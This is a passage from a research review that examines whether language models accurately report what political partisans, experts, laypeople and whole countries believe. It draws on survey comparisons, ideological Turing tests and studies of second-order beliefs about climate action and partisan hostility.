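Suppose 30 percent of party A and 10 percent of party B want to abolish a certain tax, and everyone else wants to keep it. Support for abolition is three times as common in party A, so it comes to mind when someone thinks of that party. Keeping the tax is the majority view in both parties, so it does little to tell them apart. Someone who relies on the shortcut might guess that 60 percent of party A and 5 percent of party B want to abolish the tax. They would be right that the view is more common in party A, but they would overestimate the gap as 55 points instead of 20 and mistake a minority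 of party A for a majority.

The formal measure of how representative a view *a* is of party A is a ratio:

R(a) = P(a | A) / P(a | B)

Here P(a | A) is the share of party A that holds the view. In the example, R is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 for abolishing the tax and 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 for keeping it.

If models use this shortcut, they should exaggerate most when a party's most distinctive answer is far from its most common one. Jeoung and colleagues give an example where the two answers differ and one where they match. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale, but the most distinctive was 6, which Republicans chose 2.4 times as often as Democrats did. On the liberal-conservative scale, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer. All four models they compared put Republicans further to the right of their true position on defense than on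 the liberal-conservative scale. GPT-3.5, for example, was off by 2.0 points on defense and 0.9 on the liberal-conservative scale.

That fits the explanation, but it covers only two questions. The researchers also calculated how much weight each model gave to distinctive answers, and found mostly positive weights. This adds little support for the explanation, because the calculation divides a model's error by a number that is always positive, so any exaggeration produces a positive weight, whatever caused it. For example, a model might exaggerate because it learned mainly from politicians and journalists, who write more about the parties' disagreements than an ordinary voter would.

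Assistant training might also contribute. The researchers asked an untuned version of Llama 2 70B the same questions, and it gave the same placement as the assistant version 40 percent of the time. Where the two differed, the untuned version often placed Republicans less extremely. But on health insurance it put the parties six points apart, while the assistant version put them four points apart and the real gap was 1.8 points.

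### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

People can sometimes correct a judgement once they know they relied on a heuristic, or mental shortcut. Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts based on this idea. In the first, they explained the heuristic before asking the question. In the second, they showed the model its first answer with the explanation and asked for a revision. In the third, they only asked for reasons.

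All three prompts reportedly reduced stereotyping in most models. Stereotyping is measured by κ, which takes the answer that most distinguishes the parties in the model's replies and divides its distinctiveness by the share of real party members who give it. On the ANES questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt, compared with 18 for real respondents.

However, κ doesn't measure how far the model's answer is from the survey. If a model always puts Republicans at 6, it gets the same κ whether it puts Democrats at 5 or at 1. When given no warning, Qwen2.5 72B scored 11, lower than real people scored, even though it exaggerated the gap between the parties.

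The fall in κ may reflect a smaller number of replies rather than a change in the answers. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to each count. If all 20 replies put Republicans at 6 and none put Democrats there, the ratio is 21 to 1. With five such replies, it is 6 to 1, which is smaller by a factor of 3.5. When the prompt explained the heuristic, GPT-4's κ fell by a factor of 3.5 on four questions, including health insurance and the rights of the accused. Running the new prompt only five times would produce this drop even if GPT-4's answers stayed the same, so it is unclear whether any of the prompts made the estimates more accurate.

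### Party labels and smaller groups

Models also rely heavily on party when they simulate individual voters. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave 18 models descriptions of real respondents to a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans, and had the models answer 30 of the survey's policy questions. On every issue, the models' answers depended mainly on the person's party and much less on anything else in the description. The models were considerably less accurate about uncommon combinations, such as Black Republicans. Changing the order of the facts in the description could move estimated public support by ten points or more.

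Party affiliation is a poor guide to people's views on some issues. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on up to four of 20 controversial issues. Most people did not side consistently with liberals or conservatives, and views on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main division between the two groups. A model that infers every view from party will therefore describe the average Democrat or Republican as more consistent than most real ones are.

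Huang and Lee's vaccine study suggests that this problem persists in models from 2026. All three models made larger errors about Republicans on vaccine safety. When the researchers analyzed party together with age, sex, education, income and religion, only party was associated with larger errors in every model. The differences between groups were smaller on the question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, so a model's errors about a party can vary a lot between closely related questions.

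In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) tested how models portray partisans' social lives. They described each of 100 respondents to an ANES survey by age, gender, race, education, state, religion and 2020 vote. Five open-weight models then played the role of each person and chose friends from the other 99. The real respondents had reported how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The researchers converted the models' choices to the same scale.

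Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B was off by more than a full point in some comparisons, so a larger model was not necessarily more realistic. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B instead gave nearly everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends.

The errors also varied by group:

| Group | Error shared by all five models |
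|---|---|
| Hispanic respondents | Too few Democrats |
| People aged 45 to 59 | Too few Democrats |
| People with at least a bachelor's degree | Too few Democrats |
| People who did not finish high school | Too many Democrats |
| Atheists | Too many Democrats |
| People aged 75 or older | Too few Republicans |
| Protestants | Too few Republicans |
| People in the Midwest | Too few Republicans |

Four of the five models also gave Black respondents too few Democratic friends. The errors don't follow a simple stereotype, because a model that merely treated Protestants as Republicans would have given Protestants too many Republican friends.

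The comparison is indirect. People don't choose their families, and they can only befriend people they meet, so real social circles may be more mixed than people would like. A model that correctly predicted whom a Democrat would like to befriend might still fail this test. The survey answers also rely on people's impressions of their friends and family, which can be wrong. The study is better evidence about whether simulated societies resemble real ones than about whether a model can say what Democrats believe.

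### Passing as a member

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* to check whether someone understands an opposing view. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a human. In Caplan's version, a Democrat might write as a Republican, and would pass if Republicans couldn't tell the writer from one of their own.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a 2019 experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the party at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

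Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, with a bonus for correct guesses. Neither Democrats nor Republicans did better than chance, even when judging statements supposedly written by members of their own party. Readers thought the fake Republicans sounded as Republican as the real ones, and likewise for Democrats, so the impostors had not written cautious or exaggerated versions of the other party's views. People who identified strongly with a party were no worse at pretending to belong to the other.

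The result is surprising given studies in which each party badly misjudges how many of its opponents hold extreme views, but the two kinds of study measure different abilities. To write a believable paragraph about low taxes and personal responsibility, a Democrat needs to know one ordinary reason for being a Republican, not how many Republicans agree with it.

The test may also have been too easy. One reader of the article objected that a single sentence, "I am a Republican", would fool everyone and require no understanding. Writing a hundred words with no follow-up questions may not be much harder. A statistical model trained on the texts could tell the real statements from the fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so there were some differences between them. Longer texts or a conversation might have exposed more of the impostors.

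Petrova (2026), in *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility*, describes a British version that tested reasons more directly. Psychologists at the University of Sheffield asked 600 people with strong views on Brexit, COVID-19 vaccines or veganism to give three reasons for their own side and three for the other. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each argument without knowing who wrote it. An argument written for the other side passed if that side's real supporters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments from their own side. The pass rates were 54 percent on vaccines, 64 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism, and neither side of any debate did better than the other.

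The impostors did better than those rates suggest, because the bar was an average and probably about half of the genuine arguments would have missed it too. But the researchers also made the impostors harder to spot by removing sarcasm and rewriting the arguments in the first person. Success also depends on the subject. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

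### Language models as impostors

There seems to be no good published version of this test in which a language model is the impostor and real partisans are the judges. Experimental History tried GPT-4 as a judge in May 2024, giving it 48 of the statements. It called too many of them real, even more often than people did. That shows little about how well it could write as a Democrat or a Republican.

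The closest experiment had a model impersonate individuals. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from 30 episodes of the BBC debate program *Question Time* as the politicians, journalists and other guests who had originally answered them. The 948 British people who compared the imitations with the real answers rated the imitations as more authentic, by a moderate margin when they saw one answer at a time and a small margin when they saw both side by side.

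Raters relied somewhat on what they knew about the speakers, since they judged real answers less authentic when the researchers attached the wrong person's name. But about half of the imitations differed in content from what the person had said, and only about a third were similar. Raters found imitations that matched the real answer about as authentic as those that didn't. A model can therefore sound like someone while misreporting their view, so passing such a test is weak evidence that it reports beliefs accurately.

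The raters came from the general public rather than the speaker's party, so they may have missed details that would sound wrong to a fellow Conservative. The real answers were also at a disadvantage because they were transcripts of guests speaking without preparation in live debate, and the researchers compared them with polished text.

Another difficulty in properly testing a model is that judges may recognize its statements as machine-written, rather than as an outsider's. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people could tell whether a human or a model had written the justification for a choice more often than chance, though less than 75 percent of the time. If Republicans rejected a model's statement because it was too neatly written, we would learn nothing about whether the model understood them. To avoid this, researchers could have the model rewrite real members' statements in its own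 style, keeping their content, and mix them with the ones it invented, so that judges could tell them apart only by content.

### Stating the reasons members give

There is better evidence that recent models can make a case that members of each side approve of. Stray and colleagues had GPT 5.4 answer questions from Reddit users about 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, from the perspective of each side. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated how much they approved of one answer. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", the averages were as follows:

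| Answer written for | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| The more conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The more liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The near-identical scores suggest that GPT 5.4 was about as good at arguing for conservatives as for liberals. If it had written a strong case for one side and a caricature of the other, the caricatured side should have approved less of the answer written for it.

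Approval is still a weaker standard than Caplan's. Participants knew an AI had written the text, and they had no human-written case to compare it with. Someone might approve of an answer because they share its conclusion, even if their reasons differ. One participant, rating GPT's argument in favor of diversity programs, objected that it focused on women when everyone qualified should have an equal opportunity. Some also complained of generic talking points. The Sheffield method would give a clearer result if researchers mixed a model's arguments with those of real supporters and compared how much other supporters agreed with each set.

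A model also has to include enough of a group's reasons without inventing any. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, treats these as separate requirements, called coverage and validity. If a model lists 20 reasons for opposing a tax and the group's members hold only eight of them, the list may cover everything they think, but the other 12 reasons misrepresent them. The survey recommends checking automated judges' assessments against people's, especially on views the judge may have little information about.

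Models' answers leave out many viewpoints when nobody asks for a particular side's view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,208 Americans rated whether models' answers represented their own view. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every viewpoint found in the group was represented. The models may still be able to state the missing views when asked.

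### Outside American parties

Almost all of this work concerns Democrats and Republicans, whom the models' training text probably covers unusually well. One exception, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated Swiss lawmakers using data up to 2023 and had them rate party press releases about proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The researchers compared these ratings with ones a model produced from the same lawmakers' real speeches on the proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for Social Democrats, 0.54 for Greens, and lower for the other parties. Because a model produced both sets of ratings, the comparison can't reveal errors they share. The researchers also could not rule out that the training text contained more about some parties than others.

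For religious groups, the best evidence is Shankar and colleagues' comparison of models with Asian surveys, which found that models misrepresented minorities' religious views. On moral values, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. Because the study compared nations, it doesn't show whether models can describe rival groups within one. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on rival schools within an academic field, which may have only hundreds of members, with a few prominent authors writing much of the relevant training text.

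## Telling expert opinion from lay opinion

On most factual questions, experts give the accurate answer. A model asked what doctors think about vaccine safety can therefore give its own answer and will usually be right about doctors too. This shortcut fails when experts disagree, when they turn out to be wrong, or when the question is about the public. A model that relied on it would describe a divided profession as united, and might shift its estimate of public opinion toward its own answer.

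Comparing experts with laypeople is therefore a sharper test than comparing two political parties. Suppose a model that is optimistic about AI reports that 75 percent of AI experts and 40 percent of the public expect AI to be good for the country, when Pew found 56 and 17 percent. The model has the right group ahead and the gap nearly right, but both figures are too high, in the direction of its own view.

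### How sure climate scientists are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, labels many of its findings with how confident its authors are, such as "medium confidence". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements in *ClimateX* and had models choose the label for each. The models had to report how sure the scientists were, rather than judge whether the statement was true. They chose the right label at most 47 percent of the time, and consistently overstated the scientists' confidence in low- and medium-confidence statements.

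Some of that overstatement is unavoidable, because a wrong guess about a low-confidence statement will nearly always be too high. A wrong guess about a medium-confidence statement can be too high or too low, so overstatement there is better evidence that models overestimate climate scientists' confidence.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) repeated the test with models that reason before answering. The best got 48.7 percent right, and longer reasoning made the overconfidence worse. With a search tool, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent, probably because the model could find the IPCC's own wording. An assistant that can look up what experts said should do so, but the higher score doesn't show that the model had learned how sure the experts were.

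### Physicists and philosophers of science

Scientific realism is the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists instead treat theories as tools for classifying and predicting what we observe. The debate is old and unsettled, so a model can't infer what experts think by working out who is right.

In a survey by Henne and colleagues, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements about this debate from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo answer as each of these people. The prompt for each physicist gave their field, years of experience and type of research. The prompt for each philosopher gave their declared position, such as structural realism, which should have made the task easier. The model came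 out before the survey, so it could not have memorized the results.

| Simulated answers compared with real ones | Physicists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per statement, in points | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Statements with an error under 10 points | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Largest error, in points | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) too small by | 14.7 | 12.2 |

The simulated physicists' average answers were fairly close to those of real physicists. On "Electrons exist", the two averages were within 0.3 points of each other. The simulated physicists' largest error was on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order of nature.

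The model did much worse at showing how far experts disagree. Its answers clustered around the average in a bell shape, while the real answers either covered the whole scale fairly evenly or were concentrated near one end. On a statement that divided real physicists across the whole scale, the model would typically place most of them near the middle.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also gave each group a realism score, which rises when members agree with realist statements and falls when they agree with opposing ones. Real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers, while simulated physicists scored 2.3 points higher than simulated philosophers. Both simulated groups scored lower than their real counterparts, the physicists by 7.7 points and the philosophers by 5.6, so the simulated physicists were less realist than even the real philosophers. The model ranked the two professions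 correctly, but its error for each was larger than the real difference between them.

The simulated experts were also more consistent than the real ones, who more often agreed with statements from both sides. This resembles the way models make partisans' views too uniform. The study didn't test GPT-3.5-turbo without a role, so we can't tell whether its errors leaned toward its usual answers. The model is old, and newer ones may do better.

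### Finance chiefs and their past answers

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked a much newer model, GPT-5.4, to predict what individual chief financial officers would say about the economy. They did not test whether the officers were right. They used 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025, taken from a survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve in which the officers rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100.

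For each answer, GPT-5.4 played the finance chief of that company on that date, with instructions to ignore anything that happened later. If the person had taken the survey before, the prompt usually included their recent answers. The model's average prediction was 56.6, against a real average of 60.1. Its predictions accounted for 27 percent of the variation in individual answers, but this depended heavily on how much it had been told about the person:

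| Earlier answers in the prompt | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One to three | 33% |
| More than three | 49% |

These rows cover different people, so Graham and colleagues also removed information from the prompts while keeping the same set of answers. A company profile and web search together explained about 10 percent of the variation, while the person's past answers alone explained 31 percent. The model's predictions remained informative after the researchers accounted for the previous quarter's answer, so the model did more than copy it.

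The simulated finance chiefs also disagreed more when the prompt included their past answers. Within a typical quarter, the spread of the model's predictions was 75 percent of the real spread overall, 90 percent for people with earlier answers in the prompt, and only 26 percent for first-time respondents. The predictions for first-time respondents are the better guide to what the model has learned about finance chiefs in general, and the model gave those respondents much the same opinion.

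The survey of early 2020 gives a small test of whether a model's knowledge of what happened affects its report of what people believed. It took place just before the pandemic damaged the economy, and GPT-5.4 came out years later. With a cutoff of February 14, 2020, the model predicted no drop in optimism, and the real finance chiefs did not foresee the crisis either. This is only one quarter, but in it the model reported what people believed without mixing in what happened next.

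### Predicting the forecasters and predicting the economy

Suppose professional forecasters expect inflation of 2.0 percent, a model says 2.6 percent, and inflation turns out to be 2.5 percent. The model's forecast is better than the professionals', but as a report of what they expected, its answer would be wrong by 0.6 points. Economic studies often score models' answers as forecasts, so the results are easy to misread as evidence of how well models report beliefs.

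Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters as 2,368 invented economists. They compared the median forecasts of the invented economists and the real panel with actual inflation, growth and unemployment. In the rounds from 2013 to 2023, the two medians had the same average error in seven of 16 comparisons. For growth two years ahead, the model's average error was 0.6 percentage points and the panel's was 0.9, so the model forecast growth more accurately but its answers differed from what the panel expected.

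The invented economists hardly disagreed at all:

| Forecast | Spread among simulated economists | Spread among real forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

The figures are standard deviations in percentage points. Every prompt contained the same economic data and the bank's latest press release, and Iadisernia and Camassa say it also included the panel's past median forecasts. That shared information seems to have outweighed the biographies. Removing the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy. Because the biographies did not describe members of the real panel, the model could not be expected to match individual forecasters. But it also failed to reflect that economists with the same data reach different conclusions.

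*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) compared GPT's own forecasts with those of experts and laypeople. GPT's expectations for the stock market correlated with those of both individual investors and finance chiefs, and its economic forecasts departed from perfect rationality in many of the same ways as professional forecasters' did. But investors and finance chiefs react to much of the same news, so a single forecast can correlate with both groups' expectations. The correlations don't show that GPT can identify how those expectations differ.

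In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Bybee's work with a small model, Gemma 2 9B, which read news articles and forecast 14 economic variables. Its agreement with human surveys was broadly similar to what Bybee had found for every variable except the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted that this rate would rise, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. The model's reasoning covered investors fleeing to safe assets but left out the central bank's rate cuts. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with *quantitative easing* (a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds), the model predicted a fall.

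After the researchers changed the model's view of the economy, its forecast agreed with the professionals'. But the researchers had not asked the model about the professionals.

### Laypeople and lawyers

Courts often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would do or understand, and judges' legal training may lead them to misjudge what ordinary people think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used earlier experiments on people to test whether language models could help. It tested up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

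One experiment was about someone who causes an accident after failing to take a precaution. Economic theories of negligence emphasize the cost of the precaution, but laypeople cared much more about whether most other people take it. Models answered both in their usual assistant role and in the role of ordinary Americans. The table shows how much each change to the story increased blame on a 21-point scale.

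| Who answered | 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | The precaution is cheap, not costly |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models as assistants | 8.50 | 6.75 |
| Models playing laypeople | 9.71 | 4.41 |

When answering as assistants, the models gave cost far more weight than laypeople did. Playing a layperson reduced this error by 42 percent but made the models exaggerate the effect of common practice even more. The human estimate for cost is also imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 2.6 points.

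Another experiment had answers from both laypeople and legally trained people. In the scenario, a customer discovers a $2.99 fee that the company had said it would not charge but had included in the fine print. Respondents rated how far the customer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. When told to answer as laypeople, five of the eight models gave ratings closer to the laypeople's, and three gave ratings closer to the legally trained respondents'. This split could easily arise by chance.

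Laypeople and legally trained respondents put the three ratings in the same order, with enforcement highest and fairness lowest. All eight models gave that order too, so the match doesn't show which group's opinion they were reporting. The models were also never asked to answer as lawyers, so we don't know whether their answers would have changed.

### Which mistakes people make

A model can identify a belief as false without being able to estimate how many people hold it. Exam questions allow a direct test of such estimates, because researchers can count how often students choose each wrong answer. For example, a student asked to add ½ and ⅓ might choose ⅖ after adding the numerators and denominators separately.

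*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 236 multiple-choice mathematics problems, mostly for grades 6 to 8. The prompt included the correct answer and asked which wrong answer students choose most often.

| Model | Most common wrong answer identified |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5% |
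| Random guess | 35.8% |

The prompt included the right answer, so the models' failures can't be due to lacking it. Some of their apparent errors may be flaws in the answer key, because a problem needed only ten student responses to qualify, and the most common mistake among so few is partly chance. The version of Qwen that reasons before answering did worse than the version that doesn't. Reasoning models also did worse on some tests with a single believer.

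The same study had models predict whether a particular student would answer a new problem correctly, given the student's earlier work. Llama was right in 85.4 percent of the cases where the student succeeded but in only 12.6 percent of those where the student failed, because it usually predicted success. The correct answer may have influenced its predictions about the students. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct scored 56.5 and 51.0 percent, so it leaned only slightly toward predicting success and was not much better than chance.

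Having models act as students gives similarly mixed results. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students' scores correlated with how hard real students found the questions, at up to 0.82. This worked better than asking a model directly how hard each question was, but the simulated students did not reliably reproduce the most popular wrong answers. Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly made better simulated students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had 21 models answer questions and found that their mistakes were an even worse guide to what people find hard than their stated estimates of difficulty.

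Researchers have also measured how many adults believe certain myths, but they have mostly used those figures to study whether models believe the myths too. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), people gave wrong answers to 36.2 percent of statements about autism, and models gave wrong answers to 44.8 percent. Of the people surveyed, 15.2 percent agreed that autistic people have no empathy. A researcher could ask a model to estimate that percentage, but this study only tested what the models asserted. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) takes the same approach to 50 myths about psychology.

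### The missing test

No published study seems to have used surveys to check a model's estimates of both expert and public opinion on the same claims. Huang and Lee compared models with the public's views on vaccines but not with doctors' views. *Generics in science communication* (2026) had laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the same scientific conclusions, but the models gave their own ratings instead of predicting anyone else's.

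Human survey data for such a study already exist. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI, such as creating many jobs. Each person rated 15 of the 71 effects for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts generally considered the effects more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value.

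The gap between expert and lay opinion varies by claim. Brauner and colleagues found that the two groups had similar views on AI performing medical diagnoses but different views on AI deciding legal cases. In another paired survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and the public differed by 30 percentage points on whether AI could be a fair judge and by 17 on whether it could be a teacher. A model that always predicted experts to be more optimistic by the same amount would get many of these gaps wrong.

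A survey about extraterrestrial life shows how to check whether someone's own view distorts their report of what experts think. According to *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025), 95.0 percent of 6,114 participants believed that intelligent extraterrestrials exist. They estimated that 67.6 percent of experts agreed, when the real figure was 58.2 percent. One way to measure the lean is:

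λ = (R − S) / (A − S)

R is the reported share of experts who hold a view, S is the share in a survey of experts, and A is the respondents' own view on the same scale. λ = (R − S) / (A − S) is 0 if the report is accurate and 1 if the respondents have given their own view as the experts'. Here λ is (67.6 − 58.2) / (95.0 − 58.2), or 0.26, so the reported share was about a quarter of the way from the experts' opinion to the respondents' own.

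For a model, A could be the probability it gives when asked whether the claim is true. Researchers would ask for this probability, the experts' opinions and the public's opinions in separate conversations, specifying the country, date and wording of each survey. One value of λ is weak evidence, because a model with no information about the experts could by chance guess in the direction of its own view. Researchers would need many claims, with the model's own answer above the experts' on some and below on others. They should also ask for the share of experts giving each answer, to check whether the model overstates how much the experts agree.

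Old expert forecasts that turned out wrong would be especially useful, because researchers know both what the experts believed and what happened, and the two differ. To rule out recall, researchers could add new surveys the model can't have seen. They could then give the model an argument that changes its own answer but contains no information about what anyone believes, and check whether its estimates of what experts and the public believe stay the same.

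## Reporting what people think others believe

Suppose 70 percent of a country's people support a tax, but on average they guess that only 40 percent do. A model should answer 70 percent when asked how many people support the tax, and 40 percent when asked how many supporters people think there are, even though that estimate is wrong. In this example, the fact people are mistaken about is public opinion itself.

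A model that has learned a lot from polls could therefore overestimate how much support people perceive if the real level of support influences its answer. Researchers can measure this error because they can ask the same people what they think and what they think others think.

Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) defines it narrowly as a situation in which most of a group privately rejects a norm but follows it in public, because each person believes they are alone. In the classic example, a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. Other researchers use the term whenever people collectively misjudge how common a view is. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate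 Change*, found this broader form in all 11 countries they surveyed. People underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who accept human-caused climate change by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil.

Some of this is not specific to climate, since people generally overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, as Geiger and colleagues note. A model could therefore get many such questions roughly right by moving the real figure toward the middle, without any information about the particular belief.

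### Willingness to pay in 125 countries

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested models against answers that nearly 130,000 people gave to the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. The poll asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing, but people thought only 43 percent were. The average gap was 28.7 points when every country counted equally. It was 12 points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea.

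Four models estimated the average guess in each country. The fullest prompt gave the country's name, the share of people who were actually willing, and figures on age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature. For Argentina, it included the true share, 62.2 percent, and an instruction to estimate people's beliefs about others, not their actual willingness. Argentines underestimated the true share by 24.1 points, so the right answer was about 38 percent.

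The table shows the average gap implied by each model's answers to the fullest prompt, followed by the model's average error in percentage points when given different amounts of information.

| Model | Implied gap (real gap 28.7) | Error, country name only | Error, name and true share | Error, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
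| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

An ordinary regression, fitted to four-fifths of the countries and tested on the rest, had an average error of 4.8 points. Claude did about as well without such fitting.

The true share made Claude and Llama more accurate but GPT-4o mini much less accurate. λ, used earlier for guesses about experts, measures how far each model's average answer moved from what people believed toward what was true. It was 0.05 for Claude, 0.16 for Llama, 0.46 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Gemini. On average, GPT-4o mini and Gemini therefore answered about halfway between the belief and the fact. Their average error was nearly the same as their average overestimate, so they erred toward the fact in almost every case.

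Claude's implied gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.77, but they would correlate to some extent even if Claude had given every country the same answer, because both gaps are measured from the same true share, which the prompt supplied. The average error is better evidence. Judging by how much the real gaps varied, subtracting 28.7 points from each country's true share would give an average error of about 7 points. Claude's average error was smaller, so its answers must have captured some of the differences between countries.

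### Memory or inference

The survey's results appeared in early 2024, before the training cutoffs of Claude, Llama and Gemini, so these models could have memorized them. Powdthavee and Geiger told the models not to use remembered statistics, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned, so they also changed the prompts to see which information the answers depended on.

An ablation test removed one kind of information at a time. Without the true share of people willing to pay, Claude's average error rose by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. Removing anything else made almost no difference to Claude's error. In the survey, the true share was also by far the best predictor of what people in a country thought about others.

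They then put a rich country's data under a poor country's name, and vice versa. If the models had been recalling each country's result, their answers should have matched the country named, not the one the data came from. Average error changed by less than one point for every model, which is good evidence that the models weren't recalling individual countries' figures.

A third change to the prompt gave the models a false figure for the share of people willing to pay. The figure was 15 percent for countries where most people were willing and 75 percent for countries where most were unwilling. Average error rose by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini and 1.6 for Llama. Claude's rose by 0.8, which could be chance.

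Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mostly reasoned from the data in the prompt, but Claude's result is hard to reconcile with that. Its estimates had been close to the truth, so its error should have risen sharply if it had relied heavily on the false figures. It seems to have largely disregarded them. GPT-4o mini's answers may have changed much more than its average error did. For example, an estimate that starts 13 points too high and falls by 26 ends up 13 points too low, so the size of the error stays the same. Reporting how far each estimate moved would have been more informative.

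None of these tests rules out that a model recalled the general finding. Researchers had reported since at least 2013 that people underestimate others' concern about the climate, and a model could apply that finding without remembering any figure for Argentina. But a model didn't need to recall this particular survey to give a rough answer. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, before the results came out, and it came within 9 points on average when given only the country's name.

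The models' ranking also depended on the questions. When the researchers asked about Americans' perceptions of support for 24 climate policies and related views, Llama had the smallest average error, at 3.7 points. Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0. Gemini gave no predictions, probably because of a filter on political questions.

All four models were less accurate about poorer countries and countries where fewer people use the internet. Income per person explained between 11 and 27 percent of the variation in a model's errors across countries, and internet use between 8 and 24 percent. Models are therefore least reliable where surveys are likely to be scarce and a cheap estimate would be most useful. The researchers blame a shortage of training text from these countries, so a stronger model wouldn't necessarily be more accurate about them.

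### What partisans think of each other

Partisans also misjudge their opponents, including how their opponents see them. Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, call a partisan's belief about how much the other side hates them a *meta-perception*. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether models playing individual Democrats and Republicans would make the same mistakes as real ones. They used three measures from earlier surveys:

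| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Hostility gap | How a party's own members rate its morals, intelligence and other traits, and how the other party's members rate them |
| Subversion gap | How willing people think most opponents are to undermine democracy, for example by ignoring court rulings, and how willing those opponents say they are |
| Meta-perception gap | How warmly people think their opponents feel toward each party, and how warmly those opponents say they feel |

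The hostility gap compares people's own opinions, so only the subversion and meta-perception gaps involve second-order beliefs.

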